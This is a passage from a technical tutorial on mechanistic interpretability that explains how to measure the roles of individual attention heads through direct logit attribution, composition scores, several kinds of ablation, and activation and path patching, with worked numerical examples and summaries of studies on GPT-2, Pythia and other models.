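Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. A head that copies information about the previous token for an induction head to use may write nothing along the direction that separates two answers, and would then score zero even if the prediction depended on it. This is most likely for early heads, because many components come after them, but it can happen with late heads too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, found that late heads in a Gemma model had direct attributions of zero. Ablating them still changed how strongly the model favored the sign it wrote, because later MLPs used their outputs.

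The opposite error occurs when a head writes something that later components erase. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components do this, and researchers later traced a case in gelu-4l, a small four-layer model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, the outputs of six heads sum to about −0.9 times that vector along its direction, which removes most of it.

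To check that the six heads were responding to this vector, the researchers subtracted it from those heads' value inputs and changed nothing else, which stopped most of the clean-up.

Direct logit attribution still credits the first head for what it wrote. The researchers looked for prompts where this would mislead, such as "I went to university at Michigan", which the model continues with "State". The first head had a substantial score in favor of "State" over "University". Feeding that head unrelated text of the same length barely changed its score, so little of the score could have come from the words in the prompt. The head appears to carry information about position instead.

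Across roughly 30,000 positions, the first head's score had a correlation of −0.72 with the score of the part of the six heads' output that came from the first head. The correlation with their whole output was only −0.16, presumably because these six heads also have other functions.

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference and later heads respond to its output by adding −0.9 in total. Direct logit attribution then lists one helpful head and several harmful ones, although removing the first head would change the logit difference by only 0.1. In an ablation, the gap between 1 and 0.1 would look like self-repair, even though the later heads were only responding to their input as usual.

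It's unclear how common this exact mechanism is in large models, but early outputs can also fade for other reasons. In Oskin's 12-layer model, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct attributions are therefore easier to trust for late heads than for early ones.

### Combining size and direction

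A still simpler score is the length of the head's output. In the small model, head A's output has length 1.57 and head B's has length 0.89, so by this score A is less than twice as important as B. But along the direction that separates the two names, A's contribution is five times as large as B's. The two measures differ because length includes everything a head writes, whether or not it affects the answer.

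Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine size and direction in what they call an influence score. They studied a 12-layer DeBERTa classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. For head $h$ in layer $k$, the score is:

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

$\Delta$ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the two class directions, $C$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share among all layers. Each share is a component's closeness to the sum, divided by the total closeness of all components. The closeness of a component $z$ to the sum $r$ is $\max(\lVert r\rVert_1 - \lVert z-r\rVert_1,\ 0)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

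In the small model, this gives head A 76 percent of the attention output and head B 24 percent. Multiplying these shares by the heads' projections, 2.1 and −0.4, gives scores of 1.61 and −0.09. Head A's score is now 17 times as large as head B's, because size counts twice, in the projection and in the share. The scores also no longer add up to the logit difference.

Bouger and colleagues tested the score by ablating six heads at a time and measuring F1, which combines the share of attacks the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They chose the heads separately for correctly detected attacks and correctly passed benign prompts:

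| Heads chosen by | Drop in F1, heads for attacks | Drop in F1, heads for benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Projection alone | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Share alone | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The combined score did best in one column and projection alone did best in the other, so the experiment doesn't show that combining them helps. All the effects are small, and there is no random set of six heads to compare them with. Oddly, the six heads that scored highest for benign prompts were not especially necessary for recognizing those prompts. Ablating them reduced the number of benign prompts correctly passed by only 9 out of roughly 20,000, but reduced the number of attacks correctly detected by 138 out of roughly 10,000.

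Bouger and colleagues note that the score is limited because it projects outputs from every layer onto the final class direction, even though representations change between layers. They suggest learning a separate projection for each layer, as the tuned lens method does.

### Composition scores

Weights can show whether one head is in a position to read what another writes. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways for this to happen. The earlier head's output can enter the later head's keys (K-composition), its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). An induction head that relies on a previous-token head uses K-composition. The strength of each connection is:

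$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's OV matrix. $R$ is the later head's QK matrix for keys, the transpose of that matrix for queries, and the later head's OV matrix for values. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $W$ writes only to directions that $R$ maps to zero, then $RW$ and $C$ are both zero.

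The order of the matrices affects these scores. Elhage and colleagues first published an incorrect diagram of them because their code had rearranged the product in a way that preserves its trace but not its norm. The corrected diagram showed more composition, including two induction heads that also read from a head attending to several preceding tokens.

Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ if one of the two matrices is rotated at random, where $d$ is the width of the stream. This is because $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines between the directions one head writes and the directions the other reads. The squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random axis gives $1/d$ on average. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so the chance level of $C$ is about 0.036.

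A perfectly matched pair of heads can still have a low score. If both heads use the same 64 dimensions and weight them equally, $C^2$ is 1/64 and $C$ is 0.125. $C$ reaches 1 only when the pair reads and writes a single shared direction.

### A map of all the connections

Wang calculated these scores for every eligible pair of heads in seven models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Between 70 and 89 percent of pairs, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs were above chance for K-composition and 34 percent were below it. In randomly initialized models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in each direction, so training produces the pattern.

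"Far from chance" here refers to statistical significance, and the differences in size are more modest. For one pair that Wang examined closely, a score of zero would be 36 standard deviations below chance, so two standard deviations are only about 6 percent of the chance level. The pair's actual score, 15.7 standard deviations above chance, corresponds to a $C^2$ about 1.4 times the chance level. A perfect match over 64 equally weighted dimensions would be 12 times the chance level.

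In every model, V-composition was below chance for at least half of the pairs and above chance for at most a third. This offers little support for the idea that virtual attention heads become widespread in larger models, though a minority of strong pairs could still matter.

Since nearly half of all pairs in GPT-2 small are significantly above chance, Wang kept only those that stood out among trained pairs at the same distance in layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the connected heads into five communities. One, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's known induction heads, and the strongest K-composition into each of them came from the same previous-token head. Wang recovered this known wiring without running the model on any text.

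Wang then ablated this community by fixing each head's output at its average, and measured copying on random sequences shown twice. The measure is how much lower the model's loss is on the second copy than on the first. The percentages below are the share of this advantage that each ablation destroyed:

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside community |
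|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 61% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 5% | 93% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 4% | 109% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 64% | 101% | 97% | 64% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60% | 86% | 27% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41% | 97% | 91% | 3% |

In GPT-2 small, ablating the other 25 heads while leaving the five induction heads intact destroyed 73 percent of the advantage. Ablating only the previous-token head destroyed 2 percent, and ablating only the remaining 24 destroyed 14 percent, which was within the range for random sets. Plausibly, some of the 24 can give the induction heads the same information as the previous-token head, so copying fails only when both sources are ablated. Attention scores that identify induction heads would miss these other heads.

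The evidence is weaker in other models. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads did almost as much damage as ablating the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat. In Pythia-2.8B, the community is so large that half of the heads in the same-layer control came from it. Even in GPT-2 small, ablating the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, compared with 0.09 for ablating the five induction heads, so the damage wasn't confined to copying. Wang ablated only the community already known to contain the induction heads, so we don't know how much copying would survive if a different community were ablated.

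Wang also used the weights to choose two directions of the stream that many components read and write and that mostly carry position. Deleting these directions at every layer eliminated 82 to 96 percent of the copying advantage in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.6 in GPT-2 small and by 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B. The increase makes Pythia-2.8B worse than guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, so its reduced copying is hardly evidence that the two directions have a special role in copying.

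### Channels that carry nothing

A high composition score means that a channel exists between two heads, but Wang says the map shows only potential connections, not how much information passes through them. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token for a given prompt adds almost nothing to the residual stream, even if its output directions closely match what later heads read. The later head may also attend to positions other than those where the useful information was written.

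Some large connections are even harmful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) multiplies out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to get a separate weight for each connection between tokens, positions, learned features and output logits. When the current token is "IN", the largest weight on the direct path to the logits favors "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight exists because many connections share a stream of only 256 dimensions, so improving one can disturb another.

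Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each connection changes the model's predictions on real text. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, while removing the 70 percent with the smallest weights raised it far more. For one Chinese-text feature, the largest weights were also among the most helpful. But the only way to tell useful large weights from useless ones was to measure their effects on text, which took about 537 million tokens for a model with 2.9 million parameters.

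## Removing a head and choosing what to put in its place

Ablation measures how later layers respond to a change in a head's output, which direct logit attribution and composition scores can't show. Researchers replace the head's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how much the predictions change.

### The procedure

The experimenter first fixes a set of inputs and a metric. The metric can be the logit difference on IOI sentences, accuracy on a benchmark, or something broader. Olsson and colleagues, for example, measured how much a model benefits from context by taking the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The experimenter then runs the intact model, runs it again with head $h$'s output replaced, and subtracts:

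$$\Delta_h = \mathcal{P}(\text{model with } h \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{P}(\text{intact model})$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ is a loss, a positive $\Delta_h$ means the head was helping. As Kadem and Zheng note, testing every head separately takes one pass over the inputs per head, which can mean thousands of passes for a large model.

The loss can compare the ablated model's predictions with either the right answers or the intact model's predictions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares them with the intact model's predictions, using KL divergence. This takes fewer prompts, because the intact model provides a full probability distribution for each prompt instead of a single right token. But ablation can never lower this loss, which is already zero for the intact model, so the loss can show that a head affects the predictions but not whether it improves them.

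### Where to make the replacement

The attention layer's output is $y = \sum_k W_O^{(k)} o^{(k)}$, where $o^{(k)}$ is head $k$'s weighted average of values. Replacing $o^{(h)}$ with a vector $r$ before the output projection gives:

$$y' = y - W_O^{(h)}\big(o^{(h)} - r\big)$$

Every other head's term stays the same. With $r = 0$, head $h$'s term disappears from the sum. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same thing with gates, multiplying each head's term by 1 to keep it or by 0 to remove it. (A gate between 0 and 1 would weaken the head instead.)

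Now suppose that the code makes the mistake mentioned earlier and zeroes the same-numbered slice after the projection. Let $P_h$ be the matrix that keeps the entries in that slice and sets all others to zero. Then:

$$y'' = y - P_h\,y = y - \sum_k P_h W_O^{(k)} o^{(k)}$$

In GPT-2 small, this removes 64 of the 768 entries from all 12 head outputs, and the target head's other 704 entries still reach the stream. The resulting scores bear almost no relation to the correct ones, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*

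The slice can also be the wrong size. In gpt-oss, the stacked vector has 4,096 entries (64 heads of 64 entries each), but the residual stream has only 2,880. Dividing the stream's width by the number of heads would give slices of 45 entries, which don't line up with the heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this by computing slices from the width of the projection's input, which also works for grouped-query models.

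That paper zeroes the chosen heads at every token position, whereas Li and Janson leave the first position unchanged. In their setup, the first position always holds the same padding token, so a head's output there carries no information about the prompt. Later heads may also attend to that position by default. Two experiments that both report "zero ablation" can therefore use different interventions.

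### One head, five replacements

Suppose the prompts are IOI sentences of two equally common lengths, and the first of the two names is the right answer in three quarters of them. A hypothetical head writes one number, $a$, at the last position. In short sentences, it writes 6 if the first name is right and 2 if the second is. In long sentences, it writes 8 or 4, respectively. No other component carries information about which name is right.

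Later layers turn this number into a logit difference, the first name's score minus the second's. It is $2(a-4)$ in short sentences and $2(a-6)$ in long ones. The intact model therefore always favors the right name by 4 and gives it a probability of 98 percent, counting only the two names. The replacements have these results:

| Replacement | Value in short sentences | Value in long sentences | Average loss |
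|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 or 2 | 8 or 4 | 0.02 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Mean over the dataset | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Mean per position | 5 | 7 | 0.63 |
| Resample, same position | 6 or 2, at random | 8 or 4, at random | 1.52 |
| Optimal, per position | 4.55 | 6.55 | 0.56 |

The first name is right 75 percent of the time. Without the head's information, the best possible prediction is to give that name a probability of 75 percent every time, which yields a loss of 0.56. Losing the information therefore raises the loss by 0.54, and any further increase comes from what the experimenter put in the head's place.

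Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information about the prompt that the head's output carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or give them a combination of signals they never received in training.

### Zero ablation

Setting $r = 0$ is the simplest choice, and it shows the effect of removing the head's term from the sum. In the example, almost all the damage is spoofing. In a short sentence, a value of 0 gives a logit difference of −8, so the model is nearly certain of the second name, which is usually wrong.

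This happens because the head's output has a constant part and a varying part. In short sentences, the output averages 5 and is 1 higher or 3 lower depending on the names. Only the varying part carries information, but the later layers work properly only if the constant part is there too. Zero ablation removes both. If the head wrote 5 in every short sentence, its output would carry no information about the names, but zeroing it would still shift the logit difference by 10. Replacing that output with its mean at that position would change nothing.

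Real heads can have such a constant by design. GPT-2 adds a fixed bias $b_V$ to each head's values, and since the attention weights sum to one, the whole bias survives the averaging:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,(v_j + b_V) = \sum_j \alpha_{t,j}\,v_j + b_V$$

The head therefore adds $W_O^{(h)} b_V$ to the residual stream at every position, regardless of where it attends. Later layers were trained with this vector present, so they may depend on it, as the MLP in the modular-addition model depended on the constant embedding of the equals sign.

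### Mean ablation

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset $D$, $r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\,o^{(h)}(x)\,]$. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the variation across inputs, so it tests whether that variation matters. By the formula for $y'$, the outputs of a zero-ablated and a mean-ablated layer differ by exactly $W_O^{(h)}r$.

An average over the wrong positions can still give later layers false information. In the example, the dataset mean is 6, which is what the head outputs in a short sentence when the first name is right. Using a separate mean $r_j$ for each position $j$ fixes this and lowers the loss from 0.86 to 0.63.

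Per-position means make the most sense when a given position has the same role in every prompt, as it does in sentences built from templates. They can leak information, because if only one prompt in the dataset reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own output. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Even a correct mean may be a value the head never produces. The example head never writes 5 in a short sentence, and a later neuron that responds only to values between 4 and 5.5 would fire only under mean ablation. Averaging also tends to shorten vectors, which slightly changes the divisor in the next normalization. For example, two perpendicular outputs of length 1 have a mean of length 0.71.

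The choice of dataset also matters, because the mean retains whatever the prompts have in common. A head might write the same vector on every IOI sentence and a different one on other text. The model might predict a name only because of this head, but replacing its output with the mean over IOI sentences would change nothing, so the head would score zero. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses means over natural text, which would remove that vector too. Wang and colleagues, in their study of the IOI task, averaged over sentences with unrelated names, which preserves information about the type of sentence but removes which name appears twice.

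### Resample ablation

Resample ablation sets $r = o^{(h)}(x')$, where $x'$ is another prompt drawn at random from the dataset. The replacement is therefore an output the head actually produces, with a typical size and direction. This measures how much it matters that the head's output comes from the current prompt rather than another.

The disadvantage is that a real output can carry strong information about the wrong prompt. In the example, the substituted value points to the wrong name in three out of eight cases, and the model then gives that name a probability of 98 percent. The loss of 1.52 is nearly three times what missing information alone would cause. In a real model, the substituted output can also conflict with what other heads have written about the actual prompt. The result also depends on which prompt was drawn, so the experimenter has to average over many draws.

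### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,o^{(h)} \to a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x;\,o^{(h)} \to a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two. Because $a^*$ has no formula, the constant starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent. It replaces the head's output before the output projection, so it can only write in directions the head itself can reach. In GPT-2 small, this also reduces the numbers to fit per constant from 768 to 64.

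No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation, but not to adding noise to the head's output, which preserves some of the original information. The mean is the best constant if the model's output depends linearly on the head's output and the loss is squared distance, but neither condition usually holds in a language model.

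In the example, the optimal value in short sentences is 4.55, which makes the model give the first name a probability of exactly 75 percent. (For simplicity, the example measures loss against the right name. Li and Janson's version would give 4.53.) The constant therefore encodes how often the first name is right in this dataset. If both names were right equally often, it would be 4. Like the mean, the constant also retains whatever the dataset's prompts have in common, so using it can give a low score to a head that identifies the task.

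Optimal ablation doesn't always eliminate spoofing. Li and Janson point out that if a component normally conveys exact information about the input, there may be no value that later layers treat as "unknown". The training process can also find a constant that helps later layers in a way the head never did.

### The off-distribution objection

A common objection to all these methods is that they put the network in a state that no real prompt would produce, so its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Researchers who blank out pixels or words to test which inputs matter have long faced the same objection.

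Li and Janson reply that this standard is too strict for a network's internal values, which largely determine one another, so changing almost any one of them creates an impossible combination. A new combination can still be harmless if later layers treat the replacement the same way as the original. A replacement can also be misleading when the resulting state is ordinary, because that state may be the ordinary one for a different prompt. This seems logically right to me, but an experimenter still has no direct way to separate deletion from spoofing in a real model. The optimal constant gives only an upper bound on the damage from deletion.

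Another remedy is to train the network with dropout, which randomly sets components to zero, so that the network learns to treat zero as "no information". But this produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to study. Dropout also tends to spread the same computation over many components, which makes each of them look less important.

### Changing the attention instead

In an ordinary ablation, later heads recompute their attention weights from the altered residual stream. Pattern-preserving ablation prevents this. The experimenter saves all attention weights from the intact run, removes the head's output, and forces every other head to use its saved weights.

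Pattern-preserving ablation removes a head while keeping the attention weights of later heads frozen. It measures what the head contributes to the content that later components receive, but leaves out its influence on where later heads attend. Comparing the result with that of ordinary ablation shows how much this influence matters. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, the induction heads fail after an ordinary ablation of the previous-token head. With frozen attention weights, they still attend to the right token, so copying largely survives and the previous-token head gets a low score. In models with MLPs, the MLPs still respond to the ablation even when attention weights are frozen.

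Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed attention heads to study why language models become worse at predicting human reading times as training continues. They set one head's attention weights to zero and kept the original attention of all the others. In a 70-million-parameter model, removing heads that behave like induction heads improved predictions on one reading dataset, but results across models and datasets were mixed. Because the other heads' attention was fixed, the test couldn't detect any harm a head did by changing where the others attended.

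A different intervention keeps the head running but makes it attend equally to all available positions:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{1}{t}, \qquad o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\le t} v_j$$

Giving every position equal attention weight tests whether the head's choice of positions matters, since the OV part stays the same. In the three-dimensional model, head A's values are 1, −1 and 0, which average to zero. Equal weights therefore reduce its contribution to the logit difference from 2.1 to 0, so the whole contribution depended on attending more to "Mary" than to "John".

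Uniform attention can distort the measurement, however. The average still contains information about every earlier token, so a head that normally averages over the text would seem unimportant. A head that attends mostly to the first token can instead seem too important. If its values at three positions are 0, 1 and 1 and it puts 98 percent of its weight on the first, its average is 0.02. Uniform attention raises this to 0.67, so an intervention meant to disable the head makes its output 33 times as large.

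### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson compared the replacements on the IOI task for all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. As a reference, they used each component's output on the same sentence with different random names. This counterfactual replacement keeps most of the sentence, so it should cause less spoofing.

| Replacement | Average effect (KL divergence) | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual effect |
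|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Mean per position | 0.0405 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 89% | 1 |

The small effects under optimal ablation follow from its definition, so they are not evidence in its favor. The rank correlations with the reference, counterfactual ablation, are more informative. Zero ablation orders the components quite differently from the reference, while mean and resample ablation match it about equally well. However, the reference is not ground truth, because the counterfactual output still carries information about the sentence. The average effects depend heavily on a few components. For the median component, the optimal effect is 89 percent of the counterfactual effect, but the average optimal effect is 12 percent of the average counterfactual effect.

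The differences are also large when researchers ablate most of the network. Li and Janson searched for small sets of connections that could perform the IOI task with everything else ablated. When they kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. They interpret this as a sign that spoofing had made small sets look worse than they are. The fitted constants could also have brought out mechanisms that the intact model didn't use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks.

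In other experiments, the choice of replacement makes little difference. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablated five heads of Llama-3.1-8B selected for their effect on mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. On simple arithmetic, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. These differences between the two methods are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either method. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points.

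Most of the damage came from losing the five heads' information about the particular problem, not from losing a constant part of their output. This doesn't show that the two methods agree on heads in general, because Bair and colleagues chose these five using zero ablation, and the heads were among the most important of 1,024 for the task.

In preliminary experiments on models trained to reason step by step, however, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025, *Thinking Sparks!*) found that mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. They used zero ablation for their main results, and it separated the groups sharply in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zeroing five to ten heads associated with trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Zeroing heads associated with reasoning lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, only from 30.0 to 26.6,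 a difference of one problem out of 30.

Zero ablation isn't necessarily the better test just because it produces a sharper separation. A model that scores zero on everything has probably stopped working, which could happen if the trivia heads supplied a constant that later layers need. The weak results from mean ablation are consistent with this explanation, but also with the heads differing little in importance.

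*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows more directly that the choice of constant matters, although it ablated single units instead of heads. The drops in grammatical accuracy from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or higher in most models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value and necessarily gave similar results. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is therefore reassuring only if the mean is not close to zero.

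A study's conclusion can also hold when individual scores change. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to show that removing the heads and MLPs most important for one task often damages unrelated tasks about as much. They repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

### Which replacement to use

The per-position mean is a reasonable default for testing whether a head's response to the input matters for a task, provided the prompts share a template. For ordinary text, a single mean over similar text is more practical. It is useful to run zero ablation as well, because a large gap between the two results suggests that later layers depend on the head's constant output. Optimal ablation best supports a claim that a task depends little on a head, since a low score shows that a constant can replace the head's output on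 those prompts with little loss in performance. A high score under zero or resample ablation is weaker evidence that a head is important, because the score may mostly reflect spoofing.

An engineer who permanently deletes a head can keep the vector $W_O^{(h)}r$ in the network as a fixed bias, which adds almost no computation or memory. Ablating with the mean or the optimal constant, fitted on the kind of text the model will process, then predicts the damage better than zero ablation does.

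None of these replacements isolates a particular piece of information, such as which name appears twice. To isolate that information, the experimenter needs a second prompt that differs from the first in that respect and as little as possible otherwise.

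## Swapping a head's output between two inputs

Activation patching, like resample ablation, replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt. But in activation patching the experimenter picks a second prompt that differs from the first in one fact, so any effect must come from how the head's output changes with that fact.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Removing a head could hurt this prediction because the head carries the identity of the landmark, the fact that the text is English, or the fact that a place name should follow. Inserting the head's output from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Inserting its output from an Italian version of the sentence would test for the language instead. Because patching tests only what differs between the two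 prompts, it can't detect a head that does the same thing on both, even if the model needs that head.

### Three runs and a recovery score

The experimenter calls one prompt clean and the other corrupted, although the corrupted prompt is usually an ordinary sentence with a different answer. In the IOI task, the clean prompt might be "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the corrupted one the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John". The right answer then changes from "Mary" to "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

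1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head outputs.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output with the saved clean one and let all later layers respond.

The recovery score compares the three logit differences:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

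In all three runs, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3.56 on the clean prompt and −3.56 on the corrupted one, and restoring one head's clean output raises it to −1.78. The recovery is the increase of 1.78 divided by the full gap of 7.12, or 25 percent. A negative recovery means the clean output pushed the model further towards "John", and a recovery above 100 percent means it raised the logit difference above its value on the clean prompt.

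The score is misleading if the two prompts don't produce clearly different outputs. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it on a transformer that recognizes sprays of particles from top quarks. They corrupted inputs by swapping in particles from other examples, half of which came from top quarks, and the corrupted inputs looked slightly more like top quarks than the clean ones. This made the denominator negative and reversed the sign of every score. For example, if the clean, corrupted and patched values are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3, the patch raises the output by 0.2, but the recovery is −200 percent.

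### Restoring an output and breaking one

The experimenter can also run the swap in reverse, inserting a corrupted output into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoring a clean output denoising. The two can give opposite results. For example, suppose heads A and B each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. With an AND gate, the model answers correctly only if both heads write 1, while with an OR gate one is enough.

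| Run | A | B | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | right | right |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | wrong | wrong |
| Corrupted, with A's clean output restored | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| Clean, with A's corrupted output inserted | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |

Restoring a head's clean output in the corrupted run tests whether that head suffices to bring back the answer, and it detects both heads of the OR gate but neither head of the AND gate. Inserting a corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the model needs the head, and it detects both heads of the AND gate but neither head of the OR gate. A head that passes the first test suffices only together with what the two prompts have in common, which the corrupted run already contains.

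Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron does because its saved value already reflects both words. Restoration therefore tends to find late components whose output already combines the earlier steps, while inserting corrupted outputs also finds the components that perform those steps.

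Swapping one head at a time can miss interactions between heads entirely. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) treats the output as a cubic polynomial in the changes at several sites. When the connection between sites is linear plus a constant, single-site patching can't detect 30 percent of the possible terms with two sites, or 71 percent with five. The 30 percent arises because a cubic in two variables has ten terms, and the three that contain both variables are zero whenever only one site has changed. To detect an AND gate by restoration, the experimenter has to restore both heads at once.

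### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head's output, every later component reads the new value, so the result doesn't show which component used it. Path patching restricts the change to routes from one sender head to a chosen receiver, such as another head's queries. Wang and colleagues introduced it in their study of the IOI task:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all head outputs.
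2. Run it on a second prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the second prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, but recompute the MLPs and normalization. Record the query that the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded one. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

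Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks routes that go from the sender through another head to the receiver. In step 4, the receiver's keys and values are unchanged, so the sender can affect the result only through the receiver's queries. Recording the keys or values instead isolates the sender's effect through those inputs. To measure a head's effect on the logits, the experimenter uses the final residual stream as the receiver.

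Because this procedure recomputes the MLPs, its "direct" paths include routes through them. In the earlier example with heads A and B and an MLP M, A adds 2 to the logit difference, B adds 1 plus half of A's contribution, and M adds 2 minus half of what A and B contribute together. Suppose A would add 0 on the second prompt. Patching the path from A to the logits leaves B at 2 but raises M from 0 to 1, so the logit difference falls by 1, from 4 to 3. A's direct effect without the routes through M was 2. Patching only the path from A to B lowers B to 1 and raises M to 0.5, so the difference falls from 4 to 3.5.

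Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ becomes:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test a hypothesis about which paths are important, the experimenter feeds the original prompt to those paths and another prompt to the rest. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

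Researchers used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer, attention-only model. In that account, an induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys depend on a previous-token head. The account scored only 28 percent on ordinary web text, on a scale where 0 percent is no better than treating the two induction heads as irrelevant and 100 percent means the loss on every token stays the same. Letting the induction heads also use what first-layer heads had written about the relevant tokens raised the score to 49 percent. The scale is strict, because a lower loss on one token doesn't offset a higher loss on another. Still, the simple two-head mechanism evidently leaves out much of what these heads use.

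### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. Their second prompts had three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store; Carol gave a drink to". They number layers and heads from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. They found 26 heads in seven groups:

| Path patched | Heads found | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Head to logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
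| Head to logits | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers |
| Head to name movers' queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Head to S-inhibition heads' values or keys | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate-token heads |
| Head to S-inhibition heads' values or keys | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Induction heads |
| Head to induction heads' keys | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads |
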